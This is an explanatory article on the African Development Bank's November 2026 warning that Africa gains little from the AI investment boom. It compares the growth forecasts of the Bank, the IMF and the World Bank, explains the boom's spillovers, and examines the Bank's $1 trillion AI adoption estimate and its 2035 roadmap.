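# The African Development Bank's warning that Africa gains little from the AI investment boom

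## What the African Development Bank reported in November 2026

The African Development Bank reported on 13 November 2026 that investment in technology is driving world economic growth and that Africa gains little from it. African countries host few of the businesses that receive the money, and they take part mainly by selling raw materials. Much of the investment is part of the artificial intelligence (AI) investment boom, a surge in spending on data centres, chips, power supply and AI companies, led by a few large technology firms. A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software, and engineers measure its size by the electric power it can draw, in megawatts. Its specialised chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models.

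The Bank, based in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire, is owned by all 54 African states and more than two dozen governments from outside the continent. It lends to public and private borrowers for power plants, roads, farming and other development projects. allAfrica's *AM2026* (2026), an account of the Bank's annual meetings, puts its financing in 2025 at $11 billion. Because the Bank forecasts the economies of its own shareholders and borrowers, it has some interest in presenting them well to investors. Its interest is more mixed on AI, because it also has its own AI programme to promote, and a warning about small gains helps make the case for that programme.

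The warning comes from the November 2026 update of *Africa's Macroeconomic Performance and Outlook*, the African Development Bank's forecasting series. According to the 2024 edition, the series comes out in the first and fourth quarters of each year. It complements the Bank's flagship study, the *African Economic Outlook*, whose 2026 edition appeared in May.

### The argument about AI

Press accounts, mostly in French, describe the main points of the update. In *Intelligence artificielle : l’Afrique peut gagner 1 000 milliards de dollars*, a story for the Senegalese news site PressAfrik, Fodé Bakary Camara (2026) quotes the French text of the AI passage, translated here. The Bank argues that world growth increasingly comes from technology investment and productivity gains linked to AI, but that African economies "have a limited presence in these activities" and take part mainly as suppliers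 of raw materials "with low value added". As a result, it says, the continent records "only modest gains" from the current acceleration of the world's technology cycle. Camara also paraphrases the Bank as expecting Africa to profit little in the short or medium term.

Supplying raw materials brings modest gains because of how value added is distributed. Value added is what a producer's output is worth minus the inputs it bought. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across an economy, and growth is the yearly rise in that sum. To use invented numbers, if a mine sells $100 of copper after spending $40 on fuel, explosives and transport, it adds $60 to the GDP of the country where it operates. If a manufacturer abroad buys the copper, spends another $100 on other inputs and sells electrical equipment for $500, it adds $300 to GDP there. The data centre that installs the equipment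 adds more in the country where it stands. So when spending on data centres rises, most of the extra output appears where firms design chips, build machines and run the buildings. A higher copper price would raise the mine's value added, and some African exporters have had such windfalls, but it would not bring the later stages of production closer to the mine.

The Bank's warning is mainly about the gains from supplying the AI boom, rather than from using AI. A country with no chip factories can still produce more if its banks, clinics and farms work better with software built elsewhere. The Bank allows for such gains in the longer term, estimating that wide use of AI could add up to $1 trillion to African GDP by 2035. Because the near-term warning and the long-term estimate concern different routes to growth, evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

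Most readers will have seen the claim that Africa is "missing out", which comes from the headline of Whitehead's (2026) article for the news site iAfrica, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*. The summary below the headline describes Africa as capturing "only limited benefits". The passages that Camara quotes from the Bank are closer to this summary because they describe a small gain, though Camara gives no figure for it.

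### Three forces with uneven effects

The Bank discusses AI as one part of a wider account of the African economy. According to Moussa D. (2026) in *Afrique : la BAD relève sa prévision de croissance à 4,6 %*, the Bank attributes the continent's economic path to three forces that affect countries unequally: the conflict in the Middle East, technology-led world growth, and more frequent climate shocks.

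The war began at the end of February 2026 and affected Africa through fuel. Moussa Camara (2026), in *Les 15 chiffres qui ont marqué l'économie africaine en 2026*, a year-end review of economic statistics, reports that ship traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil, had fallen by about 95% in tonnage by early March. Africa imports around 61% of its refined fuel. The pump price of diesel rose by 47% in Ethiopia and by 42% in Tanzania, neither of which has a refinery. Countries that export oil and gas earned more. Some importers had built up energy reserves before the conflict, which, in the Bank's view, limited the effect of higher crude oil prices.

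The climate threat is El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific Ocean that often brings drought to some parts of Africa and floods to others. The Bank expects the 2026–27 episode to be among the strongest on record. *Afrique : la BAD redoute un « super El Niño »* (Camara, 2026) reports that it could cut farm output by 20% to 50%, with the main growing areas of southern and eastern Africa most exposed. Some 62 million people in the regions at risk already need humanitarian aid. The previous episode, in 2023–24, cost southern African farming $1.93 billion. In July, the Bank's climate chief told Reuters that the damage across the affected countries would likely be $10 billion to $20 billion (*Africa facing $10bn to $20bn economic hit from 'super' El Niño*, 2026).

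The fuel shock from the war and the weather's threat to the harvest can reduce what African countries already produce. The AI finding concerns income they never gained, because technology-led growth mostly happens elsewhere.

### The forecasts

The Bank still raised its growth forecast. It now expects Africa's real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, to grow by 4.6% in 2026 and 4.5% in 2027, after an estimated 4.5% in 2025. In May it had forecast 4.2% for 2026, down from 4.4% in 2025, and 4.4% for 2027, according to its *Africa's Growth Holds Firm Amid Global Turbulence, Says 2026 African Economic Outlook* (2026). BizCommunity's *African Development Bank Highlights Resilient Growth And Recovery Prospects Across The Continent* (2026) reports that the May forecast assumed the Middle East shock would last two to three months.

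Even after the upgrade, growth is flat, at 4.5%, 4.6% and 4.5% in three successive years. The higher number means that the slowdown the Bank feared in May has not come, but it is only slightly above the 4.3% that the African Development Bank (2025) had forecast for 2026 a year earlier, before the war. The Bank has also revised its figure for 2025, a year already over, from 4.2% in March, in *Africa’s Economic Resilience Holds Firm Amid Global Headwinds* (African Development Bank, 2026), to 4.4% in May and 4.5% in November. Differences of a few tenths of a point between one forecast and the next are therefore no larger than the Bank's revisions to past growth.

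Growth forecasts vary far more by region than by year. East Africa has the highest forecast for 2026, at 6.7%, followed by North Africa at 4.7%, according to Camara (2026) in *Afrique : la BAD prévoit 4,6 % de croissance en 2026*. Since May, the Bank has raised both forecasts by 0.7 points and southern Africa's by 0.6, but has left West Africa's unchanged. It expects 14 of West Africa's 15 countries to grow by at least 4%, according to Camara (2026) in *Afrique de l’Ouest : 14 pays sur 15 à plus de 4 %*. allAfrica's *West Africa Growth Projected At 4.6 Percent in 2026, Remains Resilient* (2026) gives a regional average of 4.6% from the Bank's August study. West Africa is also the only region with a current account surplus, meaning that it earns more from abroad than it pays out. The Bank now puts that surplus at 2.5% of GDP, up from 1.6% in May.

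The Bank forecasts that average inflation will fall from 13.4% in 2025 to 9.5% in 2026 and 8.9% in 2027, though twelve economies still have double-digit rates in 2026. It expects budget deficits to shrink slowly, from 4.5% of GDP in 2025 to 4.3% and then 4.0%. The Bank counts 22 countries under threat of debt distress, in which a government cannot keep up its payments, and new borrowing is expensive. Africa Confidential's *Growth upgrade fails to ease debt squeeze* (2026) attributes this to the margin that lenders charge African governments on top of American and European interest rates, which have been rising. Governments that spend heavily on interest have less left for the power lines and networks that AI needs.

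### How the IMF and the World Bank compare

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, and the World Bank, a global development lender, published forecasts in October 2026, and both had also become more optimistic since the spring. Their forecasts cover sub-Saharan Africa and leave out North African economies such as Egypt, Algeria and Morocco. They define the region slightly differently, since the World Bank includes Sudan, Somalia and Mauritania, which the IMF groups with the Middle East.

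| Forecaster | Countries covered | Spring forecast for 2026 | Autumn forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank | All 54 African states | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| IMF | Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| World Bank | Sub-Saharan Africa | 4.1% | 4.3% |

The difference in coverage matters little this year. If North Africa grows by 4.7% and the whole continent by 4.6%, the remaining countries must together grow by about 4.5% or 4.6%, which is almost exactly the IMF's figure. The World Bank's figure is a little lower.

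Press reports disagree on some details. For 2027, Moussa Camara gives the IMF's forecast as 4.5% again, while Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war*, gives 5%. *World Bank raises Africa's 2026 growth forecast, urges AI investments* (2026) gives the World Bank's April forecast as 4.1%, but allAfrica's *Liberia: World Bank Sees Stronger African Growth* (2026) describes a rise of 0.3 points, which implies 4.0%. None of this changes the general picture of growth near 4.5%, with large risks. Zeine Zeidane, who heads the IMF's Africa department, told reporters that development aid fell sharply in 2025 and would probably fall another 12% in 2026, leaving the region "little room to absorb another shock".

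The averages also don't show how much growth differs between countries. *Croissance Afrique 2026* (Moussa D., 2026) ranks 52 African countries by the IMF's growth forecasts, which are 9.2% for Ethiopia, 7.4% for Rwanda, 4.2% for Nigeria and 1.0% for South Africa, the continent's largest economy.

### Why growth can rise while AI gains stay small

The Bank forecasts that Africa will grow faster than the world economy, which the IMF expects to expand by 3.1% in 2026. In the same document, the Bank warns that Africa gains little from the AI investment boom driving global growth. These two claims may seem contradictory.

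On a rough calculation, Africa's lead in economic growth disappears after adjusting for population. By United Nations estimates, Africa's population grows by about 2.3% a year and the world's by a little under 1%, so growth of 4.6% in Africa and 3.1% in the world both come to about 2.2% per person. Output per person is far lower in Africa, and at equal growth rates the proportional gap never closes. The World Bank similarly says that growth at the pace it forecasts will not reduce extreme poverty by much or create enough jobs for the young people entering the labour market.

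The Bank attributes strong growth in East and North Africa to mining and oil, a recovery in tourism and traffic through the Suez Canal. It attributes growth in West Africa to household spending, steadier economic management and investment in energy, transport and mines. In May it had attributed growth in 2025 partly to better harvests and high commodity prices. An economy can benefit from all of these while making no chips and hosting hardly any data centres. The AI boom does contribute through mining, since it raises demand for some minerals, and supplying them is the low-value-added role that the Bank describes.

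The World Bank attributes part of the improved outlook to investment linked to the energy transition and digital technologies, which suggests that some technology money is already reaching the region. This does not show that AI spending in particular has become a source of African growth, because "digital technologies" could also include phone networks and payment systems.

The cartoonist and columnist Damien Glez (2026), in *La BAD (trop) optimiste sur le taux de croissance africain ?*, treats this tension as a reason to distrust the headline figure. He notes that 4.6% looks enviable beside 2.3% for the United States and 1.3% for Germany, but says that African inflation is much higher and that energy exporters account for part of the good news. However, real growth already excludes price rises, so 9.5% inflation does not reduce the 4.6%. Inflation does hurt households whose wages lag behind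 prices, so it affects who receives the growth. Glez is more convincing when he says that Western economies are turning technology, a worldwide opportunity, into growth, even if modest, and that Africa is less well placed to use it.

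## How the AI boom helps and hurts economies outside its main centres

The African Development Bank's warning is about spillovers, the effects of spending in one country on output, prices or borrowing costs in another. The AI boom caused large spillovers in 2026. Taiwan and South Korea have earned enormous sums from exports, while countries that supply nothing for the boom pay more for imported phones and computers.

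### The size and geography of the boom

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, lead the spending on AI. Kristalina Georgieva (2026), the IMF's managing director, says in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that investment in AI will likely exceed past investment in railways, the electricity grid and the internet. Hyperscalers increasingly borrow to pay for it. In two years, their share of newly issued investment-grade bonds (bonds that rating agencies consider unlikely to default) has risen from less than 1% to 10%.

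Georgieva said on 7 October that AI hardware and related technology products make up more than a tenth of world trade in goods, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a story on 央广网, the website of China's state radio broadcaster. World trade in goods is worth roughly $25 trillion a year, so a tenth is about $2.5 trillion. This is only a loose guide to spending on AI. Trade statistics count a memory chip twice if South Korea ships it to Taiwan and Taiwan then ships the finished server to the United States, and they leave out the cost of land, buildings and local labour.

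A few countries do most of the buying and selling of AI computing hardware. China and the United States took more than 75% of net imports in 2025 and have built 57% of the world's new data centres since 2024, according to IMF figures in *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of the net trade in the hardware. Countries other than China and the United States therefore have 43% of the new data centres but less than 25% of the net hardware imports, which suggests that their data centres tend to be smaller or to hold fewer AI chips.

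### The IMF's account of a split world economy

In October 2026 the IMF raised its forecast for world growth that year from 3.0% to 3.1%. *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (David Lawder, 2026) attributes the improvement largely to investment in AI infrastructure, which has offset the energy shock from the war in the Middle East. The IMF raised its forecasts for countries that build AI platforms and, above all, for those that supply the hardware, including South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand.

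Other factors besides the AI boom have helped offset that shock. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumes an average oil price of $95.74 a barrel this year, about 41% more than in 2025. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports the IMF's estimate that closing the Strait of Hormuz would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if energy suppliers had not responded. Gulf producers rerouted oil, producers elsewhere pumped more, and buyers ran down their stocks. Together with the world economy's lower dependence on oil, this reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. AI investment had to offset only that remaining loss, and world growth is still lower than the 3.5% of 2025.

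In June, the World Bank forecast world growth of only 2.5% for 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a 'lost decade'*. Much of the gap between this and the IMF's forecast comes from how the two institutions weight countries. The World Bank uses GDP at market exchange rates, while the IMF adjusts GDP for local prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing economies such as India.

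Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026) reports that Silvana Tenreyro, the IMF's director of research, called the outlook "highly uneven". In April, 54 economies accounted for 95% of world growth, but by October only 32 did. The IMF also lowered its forecasts for about 47% of economies. In its view, energy importers with little connection to the technology industry are worst placed, because they pay more for fuel, their currencies weaken and they have no AI-related sales to compensate. Many low-income countries are in this position.

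AI probably does not explain all of the fall from 54 to 32. The war has pushed several Gulf economies into deep recession, and when some economies shrink, fewer of the others are needed to reach 95% of the net total. AI also did not create the gap between rich and poor countries. Lichtenberg reports World Bank forecasts that a quarter of developing economies will be poorer at the end of 2026 than they were before the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic, inflation and high interest rates did much of that damage.

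Countries outside the technology industry can still grow quickly. India is a net importer of AI hardware, but the IMF expects it to grow by 7.0% this year because of household demand and services. Ethiopia is also growing fast, though it has no refinery or chip industry. The IMF's warning is therefore best read as a list of pressures that a country with other sources of growth can overcome.

### What hosting a data centre adds

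An economy outside the main centres can gain from the AI boom by hosting data centres, exporting chips and equipment, exporting raw materials, owning shares in AI companies, or using the technology. Hosting attracts the most political attention because new data centres are visible and expensive. The funding often comes as foreign direct investment, in which a foreign company invests in a business or facility that it owns or controls.

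The price tag says little about the gain to the host, as the standard identity for GDP makes clear:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data centre and 70% of the cost is imported equipment, mostly servers, chips and cooling systems. The 70% is illustrative, since the true share varies with the building and with what local firms can make. Investment rises by $1 billion and imports by $700 million, so the host country's GDP rises by $300 million. Economists subtract the imports because the investment figure includes them even though they were made abroad, so the imports themselves don't reduce GDP.

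The direct effect is at most $300 million. Local builders may use imported steel, cement and fuel, which would make it smaller. If the country has few skilled electricians, the project may also draw them away from other building work, so some of the $300 million would replace output that would have existed anyway. Workers also spend their wages in local shops, which offsets part of these reductions.

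The same arithmetic applies in rich countries. When the IMF explains American growth, it deducts the large import content of technology investment, according to *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The other $700 million of the data centre adds to GDP wherever companies make the equipment. For the world as a whole, exports and imports cancel out, so the entire $1 billion counts as output.

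Construction ends after a year or two, and the data centre then starts to sell computing. If it earns $250 million a year from customers abroad and spends $50 million on imported parts and software, it adds $200 million a year to the host's GDP, which soon exceeds the gain from construction. But GDP includes everything produced inside a country, whoever owns it. If a foreign company owns the data centre, much of the $200 million is that company's profit and the money it must set aside to replace ageing chips. The host keeps the wages, the taxes and the payments to local suppliers, the largest of which is usually the electricity company. Since a data centre employs few people once it is running, a government that grants a long tax holiday gives up one of the main benefits.

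Data centres' demand for electricity can help or hurt an economy. As a large, steady and reliable customer, a data centre can help a power company finance new plants. But where power is already short, it competes with factories and homes for supply. Georgieva expects many economies to need more energy infrastructure to support AI, and says that by 2030 the world's data centres will use more electricity than Japan does today.

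### Exporting chips and equipment

Outside the United States and China, the clearest gains have gone to Asian hardware exporters. South Korea's exports reached a record $121.6 billion in November 2026, 100.2% more than a year earlier, according to Korea Pro's *South Korea’s AI export boom begins to spread beyond semiconductor makers* (2026). Chip exports rose by 264.9% to $63 billion, nearly 52% of the total. By these figures, chips account for about three-quarters of the increase, and all other exports together grew by about 35%.

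Some of those other exports also go into data centres. In October, South Korea's computer exports rose almost sixfold to $5.85 billion, and its exports of electrical equipment such as transformers and cables rose by 74% to $1.99 billion, according to *What will open the door to $1t export club for S.Korea, others?* (2026), an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The electrical equipment matters more to countries without a chip industry because it is much easier to make. Egypt, for example, already produces cables and transformers. But South Korea earned 28 times as much from chips that month as from electrical equipment.

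Taiwan makes the most advanced chips and assembles many of the servers that contain them. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that its exports rose by 44.2% to $574.3 billion in the first eight months of 2026, and that data-processing machines made up about a third of them, or some $192 billion. The IMF expects Taiwan's economy to grow by 10.7% this year, after 8.8% in 2025, a pace that few economies as rich have ever reached.

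The IMF forecasts that South Korea's economy will grow by only 3.3%, up from 1.1% in 2025, even though its monthly exports have doubled. Prices explain much of the difference. The IMF found that AI hardware trade has risen as a share of world GDP mainly because of higher prices rather than higher volumes. Real GDP leaves out price changes, so a factory that ships the same number of memory chips at three times the price triples its revenue but adds nothing to real GDP growth. Shareholders, employees and the Korean tax authorities still receive the extra income, which buyers in other countries pay.

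The gains in South-East Asia are more modest and harder to attribute to AI. The IMF forecasts growth of 5.2% for Malaysia and 8.4% for Vietnam in 2026, and expects several economies in the region to benefit from data centres and demand for electronics. Malaysia also grew by about 5% in 2024, so its growth rate alone is weak evidence of a gain from AI. The IMF's decision to raise its forecast during an energy crisis is better evidence. The World Bank made a similar revision. It now expects East Asia and the Pacific to grow by 4.5% in 2026, helped by exports of AI-related manufactured goods, though it called the boom uneven, according to International Business Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026).

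Economies that gain from the AI boom can also face problems. Spiro (2026) described how South Korea's currency was weak and foreign investors were pulling money out even as technology companies drove the stock market higher. An economy that earns half its export income from one product is also exposed to any fall in that product's price. The IMF already expects Taiwan's growth to drop to 4.3% in 2027.

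African countries can't quickly copy this route. Samsung began making memory chips in 1983, and Taiwan's largest chipmaker, TSMC, was founded in 1987. Both had had decades of state support, trained engineers and reliable power by the time demand for AI arrived. Assembly and electrical equipment, in which Mexico and Thailand compete, are more realistic aims over ten years.

### Raw materials, shares and use

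Exporters of copper, cobalt and other minerals gain when data centres and power grids need more of them. As with Korean chips, higher mineral prices raise a country's income more than its real GDP, unless mines also produce more. How much of the money stays in the country depends on who owns the mines, how the government taxes them and whether local firms process the ore.

People outside the main centres can profit from the AI boom by owning shares, without building anything. Optimism about AI lifted stock markets in advanced economies, and the gains spread to many emerging markets, according to the World Bank's September 2026 article *The global economy has been resilient — so far*. A pension fund in Lagos or Nairobi that held American technology shares would have gained, and its members might one day receive better pensions. These gains would not directly raise Nigerian or Kenyan GDP, because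 GDP excludes changes in asset prices.

Danny Bradlow, a specialist in development finance, writes in allAfrica's *African Countries Face Rising Economic Risks* (2026) that African pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds hold about $4 trillion and invest only a small proportion of it on the continent. Some of the rest is presumably in AI companies. He wants these funds to invest more at home, which could finance African businesses and would also reduce Africa's indirect stake in the boom. The benefits of that stake go to people with pensions and savings, and most African workers have informal jobs and little of either.

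Using AI could matter more in the long run than all the other channels, because any business or public service can do it and the gains don't depend on selling to a hyperscaler. Georgieva projects that AI could raise world growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, leaving world GDP about 5% higher by the end. So far, the IMF sees large productivity gains in studies of particular tasks but relatively modest effects in data for whole economies.

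Countries that are already ahead may also benefit more from using AI. On the IMF's index of readiness for AI, advanced economies are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income countries. The IMF has also modelled a scenario with larger AI investment than expected and earlier productivity gains. In that scenario, world GDP in 2029 is 0.6% higher than in the main forecast, and the United States and Asia benefit most, 央广网 reports.

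### Dearer memory chips and phones

The high memory chip prices that enrich South Korea raise costs for everyone who buys electronics. Phones, laptops and AI servers all need memory chips, and a new memory factory takes years to build. When hyperscalers offer more for the limited supply, chipmakers shift production towards memory for AI servers, and phone makers must pay more or make fewer phones. The rising cost of memory has reportedly begun to raise consumer prices in some advanced economies.

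Higher memory prices affect cheap phones most, because memory makes up a larger share of their cost than of an expensive phone's. If, hypothetically, they raised the price of a phone from $170 to $210, some buyers would keep their old phone for longer or choose a second-hand one. The extra $40 is a large sum for a household living on a few dollars a day.

Many people in Africa can get online only by phone, so higher phone prices also hold back the use of AI. Countries without chip factories could gain more from using AI than from any other part of the boom. But a farmer who can't afford a smartphone can't use an AI service that runs on one, however cheap the service becomes.

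The boom raises other prices too. 央广网 reports that the IMF warns in its outlook that spending on AI has increased demand for capital goods, building services, land, energy and skilled labour before any broad rise in productivity. An African power company that needs transformers has to buy them in the same world market as data-centre builders in Virginia or Johor.

### Competition for capital

The AI boom could raise the cost of capital, the yearly return that lenders and investors require before they fund a project, even for governments and companies far from any data centre. If hyperscalers sell far more bonds, they may have to offer higher interest to attract savings that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and other borrowers would then have to match it. Strong AI spending can also add to inflation, which leads central banks to keep interest rates high.

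Even a small rise in interest rates is expensive for an indebted country. A government that refinances $5 billion of debt at 10% instead of 9% pays an extra $50 million a year. African governments already spend an average of 12% of revenue on servicing debt, according to Bradlow in allAfrica, and private creditors hold about 45% of sub-Saharan Africa's debt. The same increase can also stop a solar plant or a fibre-optic cable from going ahead, because such projects cost most at the start and earn revenue slowly.

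There is good evidence that borrowing costs have risen, but much less that AI caused the rise. Long-term interest rates have recently risen in advanced economies, which has pushed up borrowing costs in developing ones. The World Bank attributes the rise in rates to the renewed escalation of the war. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an article by two IMF officials (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), attributes it to inflation from energy prices, worries about government finances and, in some cases, stronger growth than expected. AI could have contributed to that growth.

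The extra interest that emerging economies pay over advanced ones has also stayed fairly low. If AI companies were drawing investors away from risky governments in particular, that gap should have widened. Most African governments have credit ratings below investment grade, so they don't compete directly with hyperscalers for the same lenders. AI could plausibly be raising African borrowing costs, and its effect may grow as hyperscalers borrow more, but for now the war and government debt explain the increase better.

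### Exposure to a fall in AI shares

A collapse in AI shares could hurt countries that never benefited from their rise. The risk starts with how AI companies finance one another. A chipmaker or cloud company invests in an AI developer, and the developer promises to buy chips or computing from it. Vamvakidis and Wu describe an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion in shares and $650 billion in debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion in promised revenue. If the developer's sales disappoint, it may be unable to keep its promise. The supplier then loses expected revenue and the value of its shareholding at the same time, and lenders to both companies have reason to worry.

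From there, losses could spread in several ways. Hyperscalers would order fewer servers, which would hurt Taiwan and South Korea first and then metal exporters. Shareholders who had lost money would spend less. Investors would also tend to buy safe assets, such as American government bonds, and sell riskier ones, including the government bonds of countries with no connection to AI. The IMF says such market stress could raise emerging economies' borrowing costs, weaken their currencies and make domestic credit scarcer. A weaker currency also makes a country's existing dollar debts harder to repay.

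In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a correction in AI markets could lower world growth by about 0.4 percentage points, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*. That is slightly more than the 0.3 points the IMF now attributes to the energy shock after suppliers adapted. The estimate may now be too low because AI-related trade and borrowing have grown since January. The World Bank's severe scenario in June was much worse, with world growth falling to 1.3%, but it combined financial stress with a long disruption to energy supplies.

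A fall in share prices alone need not do much damage. On 13 October, the day the IMF published its outlook, a sell-off of AI shares spread across Asia, and South Korea's main stock index closed 5.5% lower. South Korea's exports still reached a record the following month. The danger is greater if lenders lose money, because they may then cut credit to borrowers who had no part in the losses.

### Whether staying outside gives any protection

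A country that sells nothing to the AI industry has no such sales to lose when the boom ends. Growth from domestic farming, services and construction should be less sensitive to a fall in chip prices than Taiwan's growth is. Most African banks and households also own few AI shares. Bradlow notes that the IMF credits economic reforms earlier this century with helping African governments withstand recent shocks.

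This protection covers only one of the costs. A shopkeeper in Malawi pays the world price for a phone whether or not Malawi has a data centre, and the country's government faces the interest rates that international lenders set. South Korean consumers also pay more for phones, but their economy earns many times that amount from memory chips, while countries outside the boom have no such income.

The boom's winners also have more to fall back on. The IMF expects Taiwan's growth to slow to 4.3% next year, about the same rate as Africa's, but Taiwan has a far higher income and will have two exceptional years behind it. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that recent shocks have depleted many of the reserves that emerging and developing economies could use to absorb another shock. They advise governments to rebuild these reserves while investors are still willing to lend on reasonable terms.

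A crash would bring some relief to countries outside the boom. Memory makers would have chips to spare, so phones would probably become cheaper, and central banks might cut interest rates. But this could take months, while nervous investors can shut a government out of bond markets within days. A country with large debts due that year would suffer most, whether or not it had bought AI chips.

The risk to a country that does take part depends on who pays for the investment. If a foreign company builds a data centre with its own money and demand for AI then collapses, the company bears most of the loss, and the host country loses some tax revenue and electricity sales. If the government borrows dollars to build the data centre, it keeps the profits in good years but must still repay the debt when the computers stand idle.

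## The Bank's plan for wide use of AI and its $1 trillion estimate

To remedy Africa's small gains from the boom, the African Development Bank proposes that African farms, shops, factories, banks and clinics use AI widely. Its main report on this plan, *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* (2025), estimates that AI could add up to $1 trillion to the continent's GDP by 2035. The consulting firm Bazara Tech carried out the study for a working group of the G20, a forum of large economies. The report is dated June 2025, but the Bank released it on 13 December.

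The case for wide use of AI starts with the more than 300 million young Africans who will reach working age within ten years. They will earn little more than their parents unless each worker produces more. The IMF found that output per worker in sub-Saharan Africa hardly changed between 1991 and 2024, according to the business news site Finance in Africa.

Africa has also taken up some earlier technologies quickly. *Unlocking the Potential*, an IMF study of AI in sub-Saharan Africa (Schindler, Tiffin and colleagues, 2026), notes that Africa had about 1.2 billion of the world's 2.1 billion registered mobile money accounts at the end of 2024. It also cites research finding that undersea internet cables raised employment by 4% to 10% in the African areas they connected.

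### How the Bank reaches $1 trillion

The $1 trillion is a share of a world total. According to theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025), the Bank's report assumes that AI will add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035 and that Africa will receive 4% of it:

$25 trillion × 4% = $1 trillion

The calculation needs no data on African farms or factories. Africa now produces just under 3% of world GDP, and a 3% share of the gain would be $750 billion. The Bank's $1 trillion estimate uses a higher share, which the Bank justifies by assuming that African countries make faster progress on data, computing, skills, regulation and finance.

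The Bank then adds the $1 trillion to its baseline projection of African GDP in 2035, which assumes gradual reform, investment at current levels and no extra push on AI. The baseline is $4.23 trillion in constant 2015 dollars (adjusted for inflation). With that push, GDP would be $5.23 trillion, or 24% higher.

Both totals are for the single year 2035, so the $1 trillion is a yearly gain, not a running total. The Bank's tax estimate fits this reading. Balogun, a technology journalist at the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, reports that governments could collect an extra $150 billion a year. That is 15% of $1 trillion, close to the roughly 16% of GDP that African governments typically collect in tax. If the yearly gain rose steadily from zero to $1 trillion over ten years, the running total would be about $5.5 trillion. If $1 trillion were instead the running total, the same steady rise would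 put the final year's gain at only about $180 billion.

The estimate of up to $1 trillion comes from the Bank's best scenario. In its "status quo drift" scenario, pilot projects multiply but do not spread, and Africa receives 1% of the world gain, or $250 billion. The Bank also considers a fragmented outcome in which only eight or ten countries become ready for AI and shared computing centres are underused.

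### Where the gains would come from

The Bank expects five sectors to provide 58% of the gain, or $580 billion. Agriculture has the largest share, at 20% ($200 billion), followed by wholesale and retail trade at 14%, manufacturing at 9%, finance at 8% and health at 7%.

AI would give farmers better information about planting, pests and prices. Informal outlets handle more than 90% of African retail transactions, and the Bank thinks AI tools could improve how they trade without replacing them with large chains. Factories could coordinate their operations better. Lenders could assess customers who have mobile money records but no formal credit history, and hospitals could use software to pick out the most urgent X-rays for a radiologist.

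The figure for agriculture is the hardest to believe. Farming produces roughly a sixth of African GDP. If that share is the same in 2035, an extra $200 billion would raise the sector's output by about 28%. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), the Bank's main partner on AI, has published much lower estimates. Its slide deck *Why AI may widen inequality between countries* (2025) puts the gains at 3% to 5% in finance and less than 1% in agriculture. Some advisory services have raised farmers' yields by more than 10% in trials, but nearly every farm would have to do far better than that for the whole sector to grow by 28%.

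### The roadmap to 2035

The Bank says the gain depends on five "enablers": data, compute, skills, trust and capital. It scored every African country on each of them. Africa's average is 32 out of 100, compared with 68 for the G20 countries and 46 for the rest of the world.

| Enabler | Africa's score out of 100 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 45 | 60 national and regional data catalogues that meet common standards |
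| Compute | 22 | Four shared regional computing centres, which the Bank calls "data embassies" |
| Skills | 29 | 30,000 mid-career machine-learning engineers |
| Trust | 36 | AI laws that provide for audits in 20 countries |
| Capital | 28 | $5 billion for growing companies in the five main sectors |

The Bank argues that the five enablers must advance together. A lender that wants to use AI to assess market traders, for example, needs payment records, computers to run the software, engineers to maintain it, privacy rules that traders trust and money for the first loans. If the payment records don't exist, hiring more engineers won't help much. The Bank's index does not fully reflect this argument. It averages the five enablers with equal weight, so a country with excellent laws and almost no computing power can still get a middling score.

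The roadmap has three phases: ignition from 2025 to 2027, consolidation from 2028 to 2031, and scale from 2032 to 2035. It sorts countries into four groups by capability and market size. The weakest start with digital identity systems and basic cybersecurity, while the strongest audit their computing capacity and publish registers of AI risks. Between 2028 and 2032, the Bank wants the cost of training and running AI models to fall by 40% in regions with shared computing centres. It also wants the share of small firms and public services that use AI to rise by 30 percentage points.

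Some of the Bank's goals for 2035 are extremely ambitious. For example, it wants African material to make up 10% of the text that developers worldwide use to train AI models. Its first step is a collection of 5 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, so the collection would equal about 0.03% of that text.

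### Two extra points of growth every year

The $1 trillion is easier to judge as a growth rate. Suppose African GDP starts at $3 trillion and would grow by 4.5% a year without AI, which is the Bank's forecast for 2027. After ten years it would be:

$3 trillion × 1.045¹⁰ = $4.66 trillion

For GDP to reach $5.66 trillion instead, growth would have to average about 6.5%. AI would therefore have to raise annual growth by two percentage points for a decade.

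The Bank's own baseline gives nearly the same result. Growing from $3 trillion to $4.23 trillion requires 3.5% growth a year, and reaching $5.23 trillion requires 5.7%, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. If AI adds little during the ignition phase, it would have to add about 2.8 points in each of the eight years from 2028 to 2035.

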